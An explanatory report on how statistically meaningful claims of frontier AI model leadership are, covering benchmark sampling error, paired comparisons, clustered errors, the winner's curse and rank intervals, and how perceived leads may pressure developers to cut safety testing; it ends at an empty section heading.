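# How statistically meaningful claims of frontier AI leadership are, and why it matters for racing

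## What a claim of AI leadership says

A claim of AI leadership is a claim that one model, company or country is ahead of the rest in artificial intelligence. Most such claims concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The evidence usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models, or from ratings that sites compute from users' votes. Companies make these claims when they launch products, journalists repeat them, and officials cite them when arguing about national strategy. The gaps between models' scores are often only a point or two on a hundred-point scale. Whether gaps that small are meaningful is partly a statistical question. It also matters for safety, because a developer that thinks it has fallen behind may test its next model less in order to catch up.

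In mid-November 2026 three respected rankings had different companies in first place. Google held the top two positions on the text board of Arena, a public site that rates models from users' votes between two anonymous answers. Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, entered that board in seventh place, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's boards. The same model came first on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from nine benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported. Those two models were roughly tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*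 (2026).

Within about a week, a writer could accurately have reported that Google led, that Anthropic led, or that Anthropic and OpenAI were level. The rankings did not contradict one another, because they measure different things. IT之家 notes in its summaries that Arena's scores reflect user preference rather than absolute ability. The Intelligence Index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. A model can write answers that people like and still trail at scientific research done in a terminal.

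### Kinds of leadership claim

"X leads" can mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that X has the highest score on one test. GPT-6.2 Astra, second on the Intelligence Index, was first on Artificial Analysis's test of building interactive 3D scenes, with 1318 points to Fable 5.2's 1271. It also came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields from chip design to law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that it "takes the crown". Claims like these are easy to check, but a large developer can usually make some of them because there are dozens of benchmarks.

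A second claim is that X is the best model for a particular use. The overall leader may be the wrong choice for a given job. In the week when Google topped Arena's text board, Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the site's boards for front-end web development and for agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, IT之家 reported. OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch's ECI with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and found that Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Kan and colleagues similarly warned that GPT-6.2 Astra, which led GDPx, was bad at software engineering.

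The claim that X is the most capable model anyone can use is broader still. It depends on a chosen rule for combining scores on different skills. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released the fifth version of its index on 27 October, it added two benchmarks, upgraded three, dropped three and set new weights. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led that version by one point, 58 to GPT-6 Astra's 57. Coding makes up a quarter of the index, but nobody could say that this is the correct share. With a one-point lead, moving a modest amount of weight to a test on which GPT-6 Astra does better could reverse the order.

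Even the word "model" is ambiguous, because developers sell the same model at several effort settings, which control how long it works on an answer. On a test of reading professional documents, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at its high setting and 28.0% at an even higher setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That gap is larger than the gap between most neighbouring models at the top of the index. A ranking also covers only the models its makers have tested. Arena lists a new model once it has collected enough votes, so a company's newest model can be missing for a week or more. This is one reason to be cautious about OpenAI's mid-November position on Arena's text board, where its best entry ranked 23rd.

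The fourth claim is that laboratory X has the strongest models, including those it has not released. Public rankings cannot settle this, because the leading developers keep more capable models in-house. Yet rivals often care most about this claim, because they want to know what is coming.

The fifth is that a country leads. The analyst must then also decide whether to compare each country's best model, its typical model, its cheapest good model or how its industry uses them. The Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* examines an early case that still illustrates the difficulty, though the models involved are long out of date. In an October 2024 report, the Chinese evaluation group SuperCLUE claimed that Chinese open-source models were "leading globally", but its own results were more mixed. OpenAI's o1-preview led in science and technical subjects and on hard reasoning.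 Among small models, with under ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Chinese ones averaged about seven points more than foreign ones. In the humanities, the best foreign model scored 77.10 points and the best Chinese models 76.96. The Jamestown Foundation concluded that the answer depends on the yardstick, and that the choice of yardstick may itself be biased because each side values different things.

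Claims tend to drift from narrow to broad. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the product "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and supported this with results on individual benchmarks. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI said the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 on several benchmarks, but the headline described a claimed lead "In Coding & Reasoning". On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had the two models tied on its general index and its index for coding agents, and Lee's breakdown had Astra behind in software engineering. OpenAI's individual scores may all have been accurate, but a lead in coding and reasoning is a broader claim than higher scores on several benchmarks.

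All five claims also go out of date quickly. GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

### Sampling error and statistical significance

Suppose two models attempt the same 200 tasks. Model A solves 130 (65%) and Model B solves 120 (60%), so A is five points ahead on these tasks. But people who say that A is better mean that it is better at this sort of task in general, and these 200 are only a sample.

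Sampling error is the part of a score that would change if the testers had drawn other tasks or collected other votes of the same kind. The standard error is the usual measure of its typical size. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), or 3.4 percentage points for Model A and 3.5 for Model B. Halving it takes four times as many tasks, because *n* is under the square root.

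A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, which gives 58.4% to 71.6% for A and 53.2% to 66.8% for B. The 95% means that if many testers each drew their own 200 tasks and built an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the model's true rate.

A claim of leadership should be judged by the interval around the gap between the two scores. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here 4.8 points. The gap is therefore five points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to +14.5. Because both models faced the same tasks, a paired comparison, which uses the tasks on which their results differ, can often narrow this interval. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction,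 if the models were equally good. Here it is about 30%. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, which in practice means that the 95% interval excludes zero. Because the calculation assumes that the models are equally good, a p-value of 30% does not mean there is a 30% chance that they are.

Systematic error is a different problem, a distortion that more tasks or votes of the same kind would not remove. If Model A's developer had trained it on some of the test questions, its score would be too high whether the test had 200 tasks or 20,000, and the larger test would just give a much narrower interval around the wrong number. What counts as an error depends on the claim. Arena's votes may measure users' preferences very well, but a million more would not help show which model is best at long programming jobs.

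A gap that is not statistically significant does not prove a tie, though people often read it that way. The interval for Models A and B includes both zero and a very large lead of fourteen points, so 200 tasks are too few to tell whether the models are about equal. To show that they are, a tester has to decide in advance how small a gap is negligible, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fit inside that margin. With a margin of two points either way and two models that both score around 62%, that takes roughly 4,500 tasks, even if the observed scores match exactly. IT之家 treats Arena scores that differ by less than the margin of error as ties, and in mid-November it counted Google's two leading models, four points apart, as tied for first. This is a sensible way to rank models, but a tie in the ranking means only that the votes did not establish which model was better, not that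 the two are equally good.

Very small gaps require very large samples to be statistically significant. The best foreign model and the best Chinese model are 0.14 points apart on SuperCLUE's humanities tasks. If those were pass-or-fail tasks with independent results, it would take nearly 700,000 of them for a gap that size to be significant.

With enough data, though, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. If Models A and B each attempt 40,000 tasks and solve 61% and 60% of them, the interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 points and the p-value is below 1%. Model A is almost certainly better, but only by about one task in every hundred, and a buyer might reasonably ignore that advantage if A costs more. On the Intelligence Index, Gemini 4 Neon scored one point above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis found that it also cost about 17% less per task and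 finished in roughly 40% less time, which will matter more to most customers than the extra point.

Whether a lead is strategically important is a separate question, which depends on whether the gap changes what the leader can do or what its rivals must do. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Which of the top two was ahead therefore made no difference to whether AI could take over that job. But a lead of a few points could matter a great deal if it let a model do some dangerous or valuable task reliably, and a lead that is only noise could matter if a rival believed in it.

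### Races and safety corner-cutting

In AI safety, a race is a contest in which the reward depends heavily on being ahead or arriving first, and in which a competitor can go faster by giving up something else it values. This is narrower than ordinary business competition, which is mostly over price and quality. AI developers may go faster by cutting corners on safety, which means reducing tests, safeguards or delay to develop or release sooner.

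Corner-cutting is hard to observe from outside because that definition includes the motive. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. A company could keep up that pace by skipping checks, but it could equally do so by automating them or by releasing small variations on a model it has already tested. To show that a developer cut corners, one would need to know what testing it would have done with less pressure from rivals, and why it did less.

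The worry is that leadership claims add to the pressure to race, in five steps. Testers score the models, and someone ranks them by score. A company or newspaper then publicly claims that a developer is ahead. People at a rival developer or in a government form a belief, true or not, about who is ahead and by how much, which is called a perceived lead. Then someone with authority makes a decision about safety, such as how long to test the next model or whether to wait.

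The first three links are public, and GPT-6 Astra's launch shows how much can change between them. The fourth is harder to see. Executives at a rival laboratory know how their own unreleased models perform, so they may pay little attention to a public leaderboard. Officials and investors have less private information and may rely on it more. The last link is uncertain even in theory, because the same belief could speed a developer up or slow it down. A developer that thinks it is behind might cut testing to catch up, or might conclude that the race is lost and stop hurrying. One that thinks it is comfortably ahead can take more care, though it may also fear losing its position. Error bars have no direct effect at this stage, because a decision-maker who believes in a one-point lead will act on it whether or not the data could support it.

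## How much noise a benchmark score carries

Whether the data can support a one-point lead depends first on the sampling error in the scores. Much current practice on this question comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide written at Anthropic that applies standard methods from experiment design to language-model tests.

### The standard error and the population behind it

A solved task has the value 1 and a failed task the value 0. If a model can solve a share *p* of all tasks of some kind, the average value of a randomly drawn task is *p*. A single task's value is 1−*p* above that average with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1−*p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is *p*(1−*p*)² + (1−*p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1−*p*). Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of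 the result is the standard error used for Models A and B, √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). The true *p* is unknown, so testers use the observed score instead.

Suppose two models solve 396 and 392 of the same 500 tasks, or 79.2% and 78.4%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points and a 95% interval of about ±3.6 points.

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of questions, and the standard error describes how well the score estimates success across that population. No such draw actually takes place. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, has 500 tasks from 12 Python repositories that its makers chose, so its "population" is roughly whatever other tasks the same procedure might have produced.

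There is less uncertainty in a claim about only those 500 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is success on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is success on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A significant difference in benchmark accuracy is enough for a company to claim that its model solved more of SWE-bench Verified, but to claim that the model is better at programming, the company needs a significant difference in generalized accuracy.

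### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If the two results were independent, the 0.8-point gap would have a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval of ±5.1, from −4.3 to +5.9. But that calculation treats the models as if they had sat different exams. They sat the same one, and a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this. Suppose the results break down as follows:

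| | Second model solves | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| First model solves | 369 | 27 |
| First model fails | 23 | 81 |

The models disagree on 50 of the 500 tasks, so the difference between their scores is +1 on 27 tasks, −1 on 23 and zero on the other 450. The variance of that difference is 50/500 − (4/500)², or about 0.1, and the standard error of the gap is √(0.1/500), or 1.4 points. The interval shrinks to ±2.8 points and now runs from −2.0 to +3.6. This large improvement requires no extra test runs, but zero is still well inside the interval.

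McNemar's test applies the same idea to the p-value. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The common form of the statistic is (|*b*−*c*|−1)²/(*b*+*c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of disagreements going each way. Subtracting 1 corrects for fitting a smooth curve to whole-number counts. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 19 models, uses this form. For 27 against 23, the statistic is 9/50, or 0.18, and the p-value is 0.67. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of Yiddish models, calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly, and that method also gives 0.67 here. With 50 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 33 to 17, a gap of 3.2 points, to reach significance.

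The number of disagreements therefore matters as much as the number of tasks. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), a Gemini model and a Grok model disagreed on only 23 of 546 cases, with one model right on 17 and the other on 6. That gave a p-value of 0.035 for a two-point gap, although it rose to 0.104 after a correction for testing four pairs of models. *DRBENCHER* (2026) compared older models on 268 research questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a difference that was not significant under McNemar's test (p = 0.24). The difference between Opus and GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was clearly significant.

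Two frontier models may disagree on more than 50 of 500 tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. At 79% on 500 tasks, that implies about 83 disagreements and an interval of ±3.6 points around the gap. Readers of launch announcements normally see only the totals and cannot run McNemar's test without the task-by-task results, but they can use the interval around one score as a fair guess at the interval around the gap.

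### How many tasks it would take

Statistical power is the probability that a test will find a real gap of a given size statistically significant. If one model is truly 0.8 points better than another and their results differ on a tenth of tasks, a comparison on a 500-task benchmark has about a 9% chance of detecting the gap.

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a gap of *δ* between two models. With one run per model, it is *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/*δ*², where *V* is the variance of the task-by-task difference in their scores. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If *V* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.008, a test needs about 12,000 tasks. The disagreement rate implied by Wang's rule raises that to about 20,000. Testers who ignored the pairing would need about 41,000.

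By the same formula, 500 tasks can reliably detect a gap of about four points, or five by Wang's rule. In Miller's worked example, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Many of the hardest tests are far smaller, in large part because tasks are expensive to make. GDPx has 206 tasks, and Wang puts Terminal-Bench, a test of agents working at a command line, at fewer than 100. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, cite a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to make. A company would need a much larger benchmark than that to establish a lead of under one point between two typical frontier models in a single run.

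### Repeated runs of the same model

A language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so part of the noise in a score comes from the model's answers and part from the choice of tasks. Averaging several runs is cheaper than writing more tasks, but it reduces only the noise from the model's answers.

Miller illustrates the limit with a model whose chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Treating five runs of 500 tasks as 2,500 separate tasks would shrink the ±3.6 in the example to ±1.6, which would be correct only if the model had the same chance of solving every task.

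Paired comparisons gain more from repetition, because pairing has already removed much of the noise from the choice of tasks. Wang found that the remaining noise is mostly variation between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant with one run each and no pairing. Pairing and averaging over enough runs lower that to 2 to 4 points. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, the choice of problems typically accounts for less than a fifth of the paired variance. If the same held in the 500-task example, unlimited reruns would reduce the requirement from 12,000 tasks to under 2,500, which is still about five times the size of the test.

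Reporting only run-to-run noise is also a mistake, and Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals for this. Such intervals measure only how much a score varies when the same model repeats the same tasks, so a model that gave identical answers every time would have an error bar of zero, even on a ten-task test.

### Questions that come in groups

The standard error formula also assumes that tasks are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about one text or several versions of one problem. If a model misreads a passage, it may get every question about that passage wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between results within a group of related questions. If those results are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation.

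Clustering can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and for the Anthropic models Miller tested, its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which translates 250 math questions into ten languages, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly by drawing many 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic, which makes variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The standard deviation of a small model's scores was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the tests used ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary formula still gave about 3.4 points in the second case.

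The usual planning rule multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m*−1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of tasks per group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. *ρ* is much lower for SWE-bench Verified than for GSM-Symbolic. Qiu put it at about 0.034 between tasks from the same repository for a typical system. But the groups are large. If the 500 tasks were spread evenly, there would be about 42 per repository and the multiplier would be about 1.5, which would widen ±3.6 to ±5.5 when generalising to other repositories. The tasks are actually spread unevenly, which makes the multiplier larger. Grouping may add less uncertainty to the gap between two models than to either score, since both models are tested on the same easy and hard repositories.

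Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from just two repositories and estimated the error by resampling whole repositories, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time.

### Very small tests

The 1.96 in these intervals comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which approximates the distribution of average scores better as the number of tasks grows. On small tests the approximation can fail badly. If a model solves all 20 tasks on a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If it solves 19, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

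Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small tests in which they knew the model's true success rate. Even with 100 tasks, the usual "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which contains all the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed score. It runs from 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20, and from 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. At 396 out of 500, the choice of method hardly matters, because the Wilson interval differs from the usual one by only about 0.2 points at each end.

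They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely and then update on the results. Unlike a p-value, this approach gives the probability that one model is better than another. For the 27-to-23 split, a simple version with a flat starting assumption puts the probability that the first model is better at about 71%, which is some evidence, but less than most people would want before declaring a leader.

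### What the error bars on a chart mean

Many charts show bars of one standard error on each side of a score, which contain the true value only about 68% of the time. Arawjo says in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that readers tend to treat these bars as near-certain limits. On a 500-task test, the bars for scores of 79.2% and 75.4% do not overlap, but the p-value for the difference would be about 0.15 if the results were independent.

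The opposite error happens with 95% intervals. If two of them do not overlap, the gap is normally significant. Arawjo notes that the p-value is about 0.006 when they just touch, so requiring no overlap is much stricter than using the usual 5% threshold. But overlapping intervals do not prove a tie, or even that the gap is insignificant. Suppose the second model in the example had solved 378 tasks instead of 392. The two intervals would run from 75.6% to 82.8% and from 71.8% to 79.4%, overlapping by almost four points. If the models disagreed on 50 tasks, the split would be 34 to 16, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.02.

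Under a checklist for conference authors, reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), error bars of one standard error are acceptable if labelled, but two is preferable. Authors should also state which sources of variation the bars cover. AI developers often fall short of these standards. Arawjo found that some of their recent charts had no error bars, and that most of the bars he did find were standard errors, many without a clear label. Google DeepMind gave standard errors for a mathematics system, while Scale AI printed a "±" and called it only a "range". The only exception he found was the evaluation group METR, which labelled its bars as 95% intervals. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without giving a confidence level. The bootstrap recalculates a score on many random resamples of the results. Resampling only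 within problems would leave the set of problems fixed, so these bars would cover only run-to-run noise.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes the model's testing. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of the card's capability results, the scores were averages over five trials. Mythos Preview scored 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%. That gap is less than half a question, and a single run at that level has a 95% interval of about ±3.2 points.

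A half-point difference in benchmark scores can mean little. According to Agentpedia's summary of their launch, Claude Fable 5 averaged 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified over five trials and Claude Mythos 5 averaged 95.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable, so the half point may come from the safeguards or from noise, but not from a more capable underlying model. Anthropic sometimes acknowledges this kind of uncertainty itself. It described the factual accuracy of Mythos 5.1 as slightly below that of Mythos 5, but "within error bars".

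Some leads are far too large for sampling error to explain. Terminal-Bench-Science tests scientific investigations at a command line. Vellum, an AI software company, reported the scores from Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5.1: 52.6% for Fable 5.1, 29.0% for Claude Opus 5, 24.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Even with a standard error of 4.5 points for each model, and treating the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 runs from about 11 to 36 points. The order of the other three models is unresolved.

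## What changes when a winner is picked from many models

The tests described so far are designed for two models that someone chose before seeing the results. A leaderboard's winner is known only afterward, because it is whichever model scored highest, and that depends partly on luck.

If ten equally good models take a 500-task test on which each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, any one model is as likely to score too high as too low, but the highest of the ten scores is almost always too high. If the errors were independent, the top score would exceed the winner's true ability by 2.8 points on average, or by 4.5 points with a hundred equally good models. Real models tend to fail the same tasks, so they share some of their errors, and shared errors do not affect which model wins. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found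 a typical correlation of 0.5 between the scores of models from different developers. With that correlation, the average excess for ten models falls to about 2.0 points.

The top score tends to overstate the winner's true performance, an effect known as the winner's curse. Economists know it from auctions of oil leases, where the company that most overestimates the oil in the ground tends to bid highest. The effect is strongest when competitors are close. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulated two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The winning score averaged 51.5%, but the winner's true rate averaged 50.3%, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the models were ten points apart, the winning score overstated the winner's true rate by less than a hundredth of a point on average.

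### Why separate intervals are not enough

Even if a leaderboard gives a correct 95% interval for every score, it may not show whether the first-ranked model is really the best, because each interval covers only one model's score and being the best depends on how all the models compare.

Ten models make 45 pairs. If the models are equally good and a tester compares the highest scorer with the lowest, an ordinary test at the 5% level will find a "significant" difference more than 60% of the time. The 5% error rate applies only to a pair the tester picked in advance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 45 pairs would need a p-value of about 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it also makes real differences harder to detect.

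*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests how often a leaderboard's reported winner is truly the best model. It uses simulated data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of downloadable models. When the simulation redrew the test prompts, the reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time. The paper proposes replacing the single winner with a confidence set, a list of every model that could plausibly be the best. A model drops off the list only if it trails by more than chance could explain, after allowing for all the comparisons at once. These lists contained the true best model at least 95% of the time, but each included 8 to 35 models.

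Lower positions are often just as uncertain. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the first version of the same leaderboard. The higher-ranked model was significantly better in only three pairs, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. The main reason was that neighbours had very similar scores on a board of nearly 400 models, not that the test was too small, since it had more than 28,000 questions.

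The ranking at the top of a large test can be somewhat clearer. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close for the test to separate reliably, rising to six after allowing for the correlation between questions on the same subject.

### Correcting the winner's score

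Xu and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much luck a leaderboard's scores contain. They define the rank-induced bias at position *k* as

*b*(*k*) = E[observed score of the model at rank *k* − true score of that model],

where E is the average over many hypothetical tests of the same size. The winner's curse is *b*(1). Models near the bottom of a group of equals have the opposite problem, because bad luck helped put them there.

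Nobody knows the true scores, so the method treats the published results as the truth and simulates new tests from them. For SWE-bench Verified, a program makes 268 random draws from the 500 tasks, and the same task can be drawn more than once. For each draw, it uses every entry's result on that task, which preserves the entries' tendency to fail on the same tasks. It then ranks the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks and compares the winner's score with that entry's score on all 500. The program repeats this 5,000 times and averages the differences.

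If two equally good entries happened to score 79% and 78%, an ordinary bootstrap, which draws 500 tasks each time, would treat the one-point gap as real, and the first entry would win too often. Drawing only 268 tasks adds noise, so near-equals swap places more often. It also exaggerates the winner's luck, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. The last step therefore multiplies the average difference by √(268/500), or 0.73.

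The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of February 2026 had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.90 points to the leaders' scores, which is the average of the corrections for first place (1.12 points) and second place. Correcting for luck lowers the leaders to 78.3% and the third entry from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the lead shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

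The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the rises were smaller than the 0.90-point correction, but 13 rises with that median add up to at least 5.6 points. The benchmark could therefore show that the best systems improved over the year, but often not that a new record-holder was better than the previous one.

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random 200 times, picked a winner on one half and scored it on the other. Winners scored an average of 2.38 points higher on the half used to pick them. After the correction, the average error was 0.73 points. They also simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every true score. The winner's average overstatement fell from 1.41 points to 0.21 with the correction, compared with 0.46 with an ordinary bootstrap. The typical size of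 the error in an individual winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the method estimates only how lucky winners are on average.

The correction depends partly on how many tasks the program draws. The number Xu and colleagues chose gives the smallest correction in the range they tried, and drawing far fewer tasks would raise the first-place correction on SWE-bench Verified from 1.12 to 1.91 points. The method can also subtract too much when one model clearly leads. In the simulated contest with a ten-point gap, it subtracted 0.18 points although there was almost no bias to remove.

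### Rank intervals and leading tiers

In the same simulated tests on SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry 26.4%. These figures measure how often each entry wins on a random draw of 268 tasks, not the probability that it is truly the best. A draw of 268 tasks is a noisier test than the full 500, but if the order were nearly settled, the three figures would still not be so close.

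A rank interval is the range of positions that a model could plausibly hold. Xu and colleagues take the middle 80% of each entry's simulated positions. Both leaders could be anywhere from first to sixth, and the fourth entry anywhere from second to thirteenth. The leading tier is the group of models that the data cannot separate from the top one. Xu and colleagues form it by starting with the first entry and adding the next ones in order for as long as all the intervals in the group share at least one position. On SWE-bench Verified the leading tier has 13 entries, all of which could plausibly be sixth.

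The tier grows from 13 entries with the default 80% intervals to 15 with 90%, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%. The default is lenient by the usual standards of research, so a count of 13 entries sharing the lead is, if anything, too low.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks in all, including these eight:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Corrected (%) | Entries in leading tier |
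|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 4 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 1 |

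The first-place correction was more than one point on seven of the 14. The largest, 3.86 points, was on LiveBench's instruction-following section, which has only 50 questions. On WildBench, which uses requests from real users, the correction was only 0.09 points but two models still shared the leading tier, so a small correction does not guarantee a clear winner.

Only two of the 14 benchmarks had a single clear leader. Tau2 Telecom tests customer-service agents on phone and internet problems, and the pooled LiveBench test covers coding, language and instruction following. Neither is especially large, but their leaders were far enough ahead to win 94.3% and 99.0% of the simulated tests, respectively. A second model joins Telecom's leading tier with 90% intervals, and only LiveBench still has a single leader with 95% intervals. The LiveBench results date from April 2025, so its leading model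 is long out of date.

### What the tiers leave out

An entry on SWE-bench Verified is a model plus its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts and retries. Both tied leaders used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, in different scaffolds. The same model scored 76.8% in a third scaffold, at a different effort setting. So a company that uses the board to claim it has the best model is partly taking credit for the scaffold. The method also uses the results as reported, so it cannot correct for run-to-run variation or the benchmark's faulty tests.

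Xu and colleagues' calculations treat tasks as independent draws, although SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from just 12 repositories. When they allowed results on tasks from the same repository to be correlated, the first-place correction barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to four and the third entry became the most frequent winner. The two tiers are not strictly comparable, because the main version used smaller draws, which add noise, and the repository version did not. With so few repositories, Xu and colleagues treat the repository version only as a stress test. The conclusion that no entry clearly leads still holds, but the leading tier's size of 13 is less certain.

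Rank intervals from simulated tests also aren't guaranteed to contain the true rank at a stated rate. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found that intervals from an ordinary bootstrap contained the true rank only about 66% of the time when some models were exactly tied. They build theirs from pairwise tests instead. If three models are significantly better than a given model, its best possible rank is fourth, and if five of 20 are significantly worse, its worst possible rank is fifteenth. After a correction for multiple comparisons, these intervals contained the true rank about 98% of the time in the simulations with ties. Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks to reduce the problem with ties, but their intervals still lack a guaranteed rate.

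The right interval also depends on what would change in a new test, such as the question wording or the subjects. A second paper by Neuhof and Benjamini, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), compared 15 models on MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, with each question worded in 100 ways. Neuhof and Benjamini found a clear order both when they treated every answer as a separate observation and when they asked how much the order would change with new wordings. But when they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider set, the intervals overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth. Rankings varied more across subjects than across wordings, even when the comparison used only 57 wordings to match the number of subjects. The clear order therefore holds for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

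### Repeated updates and hidden candidates

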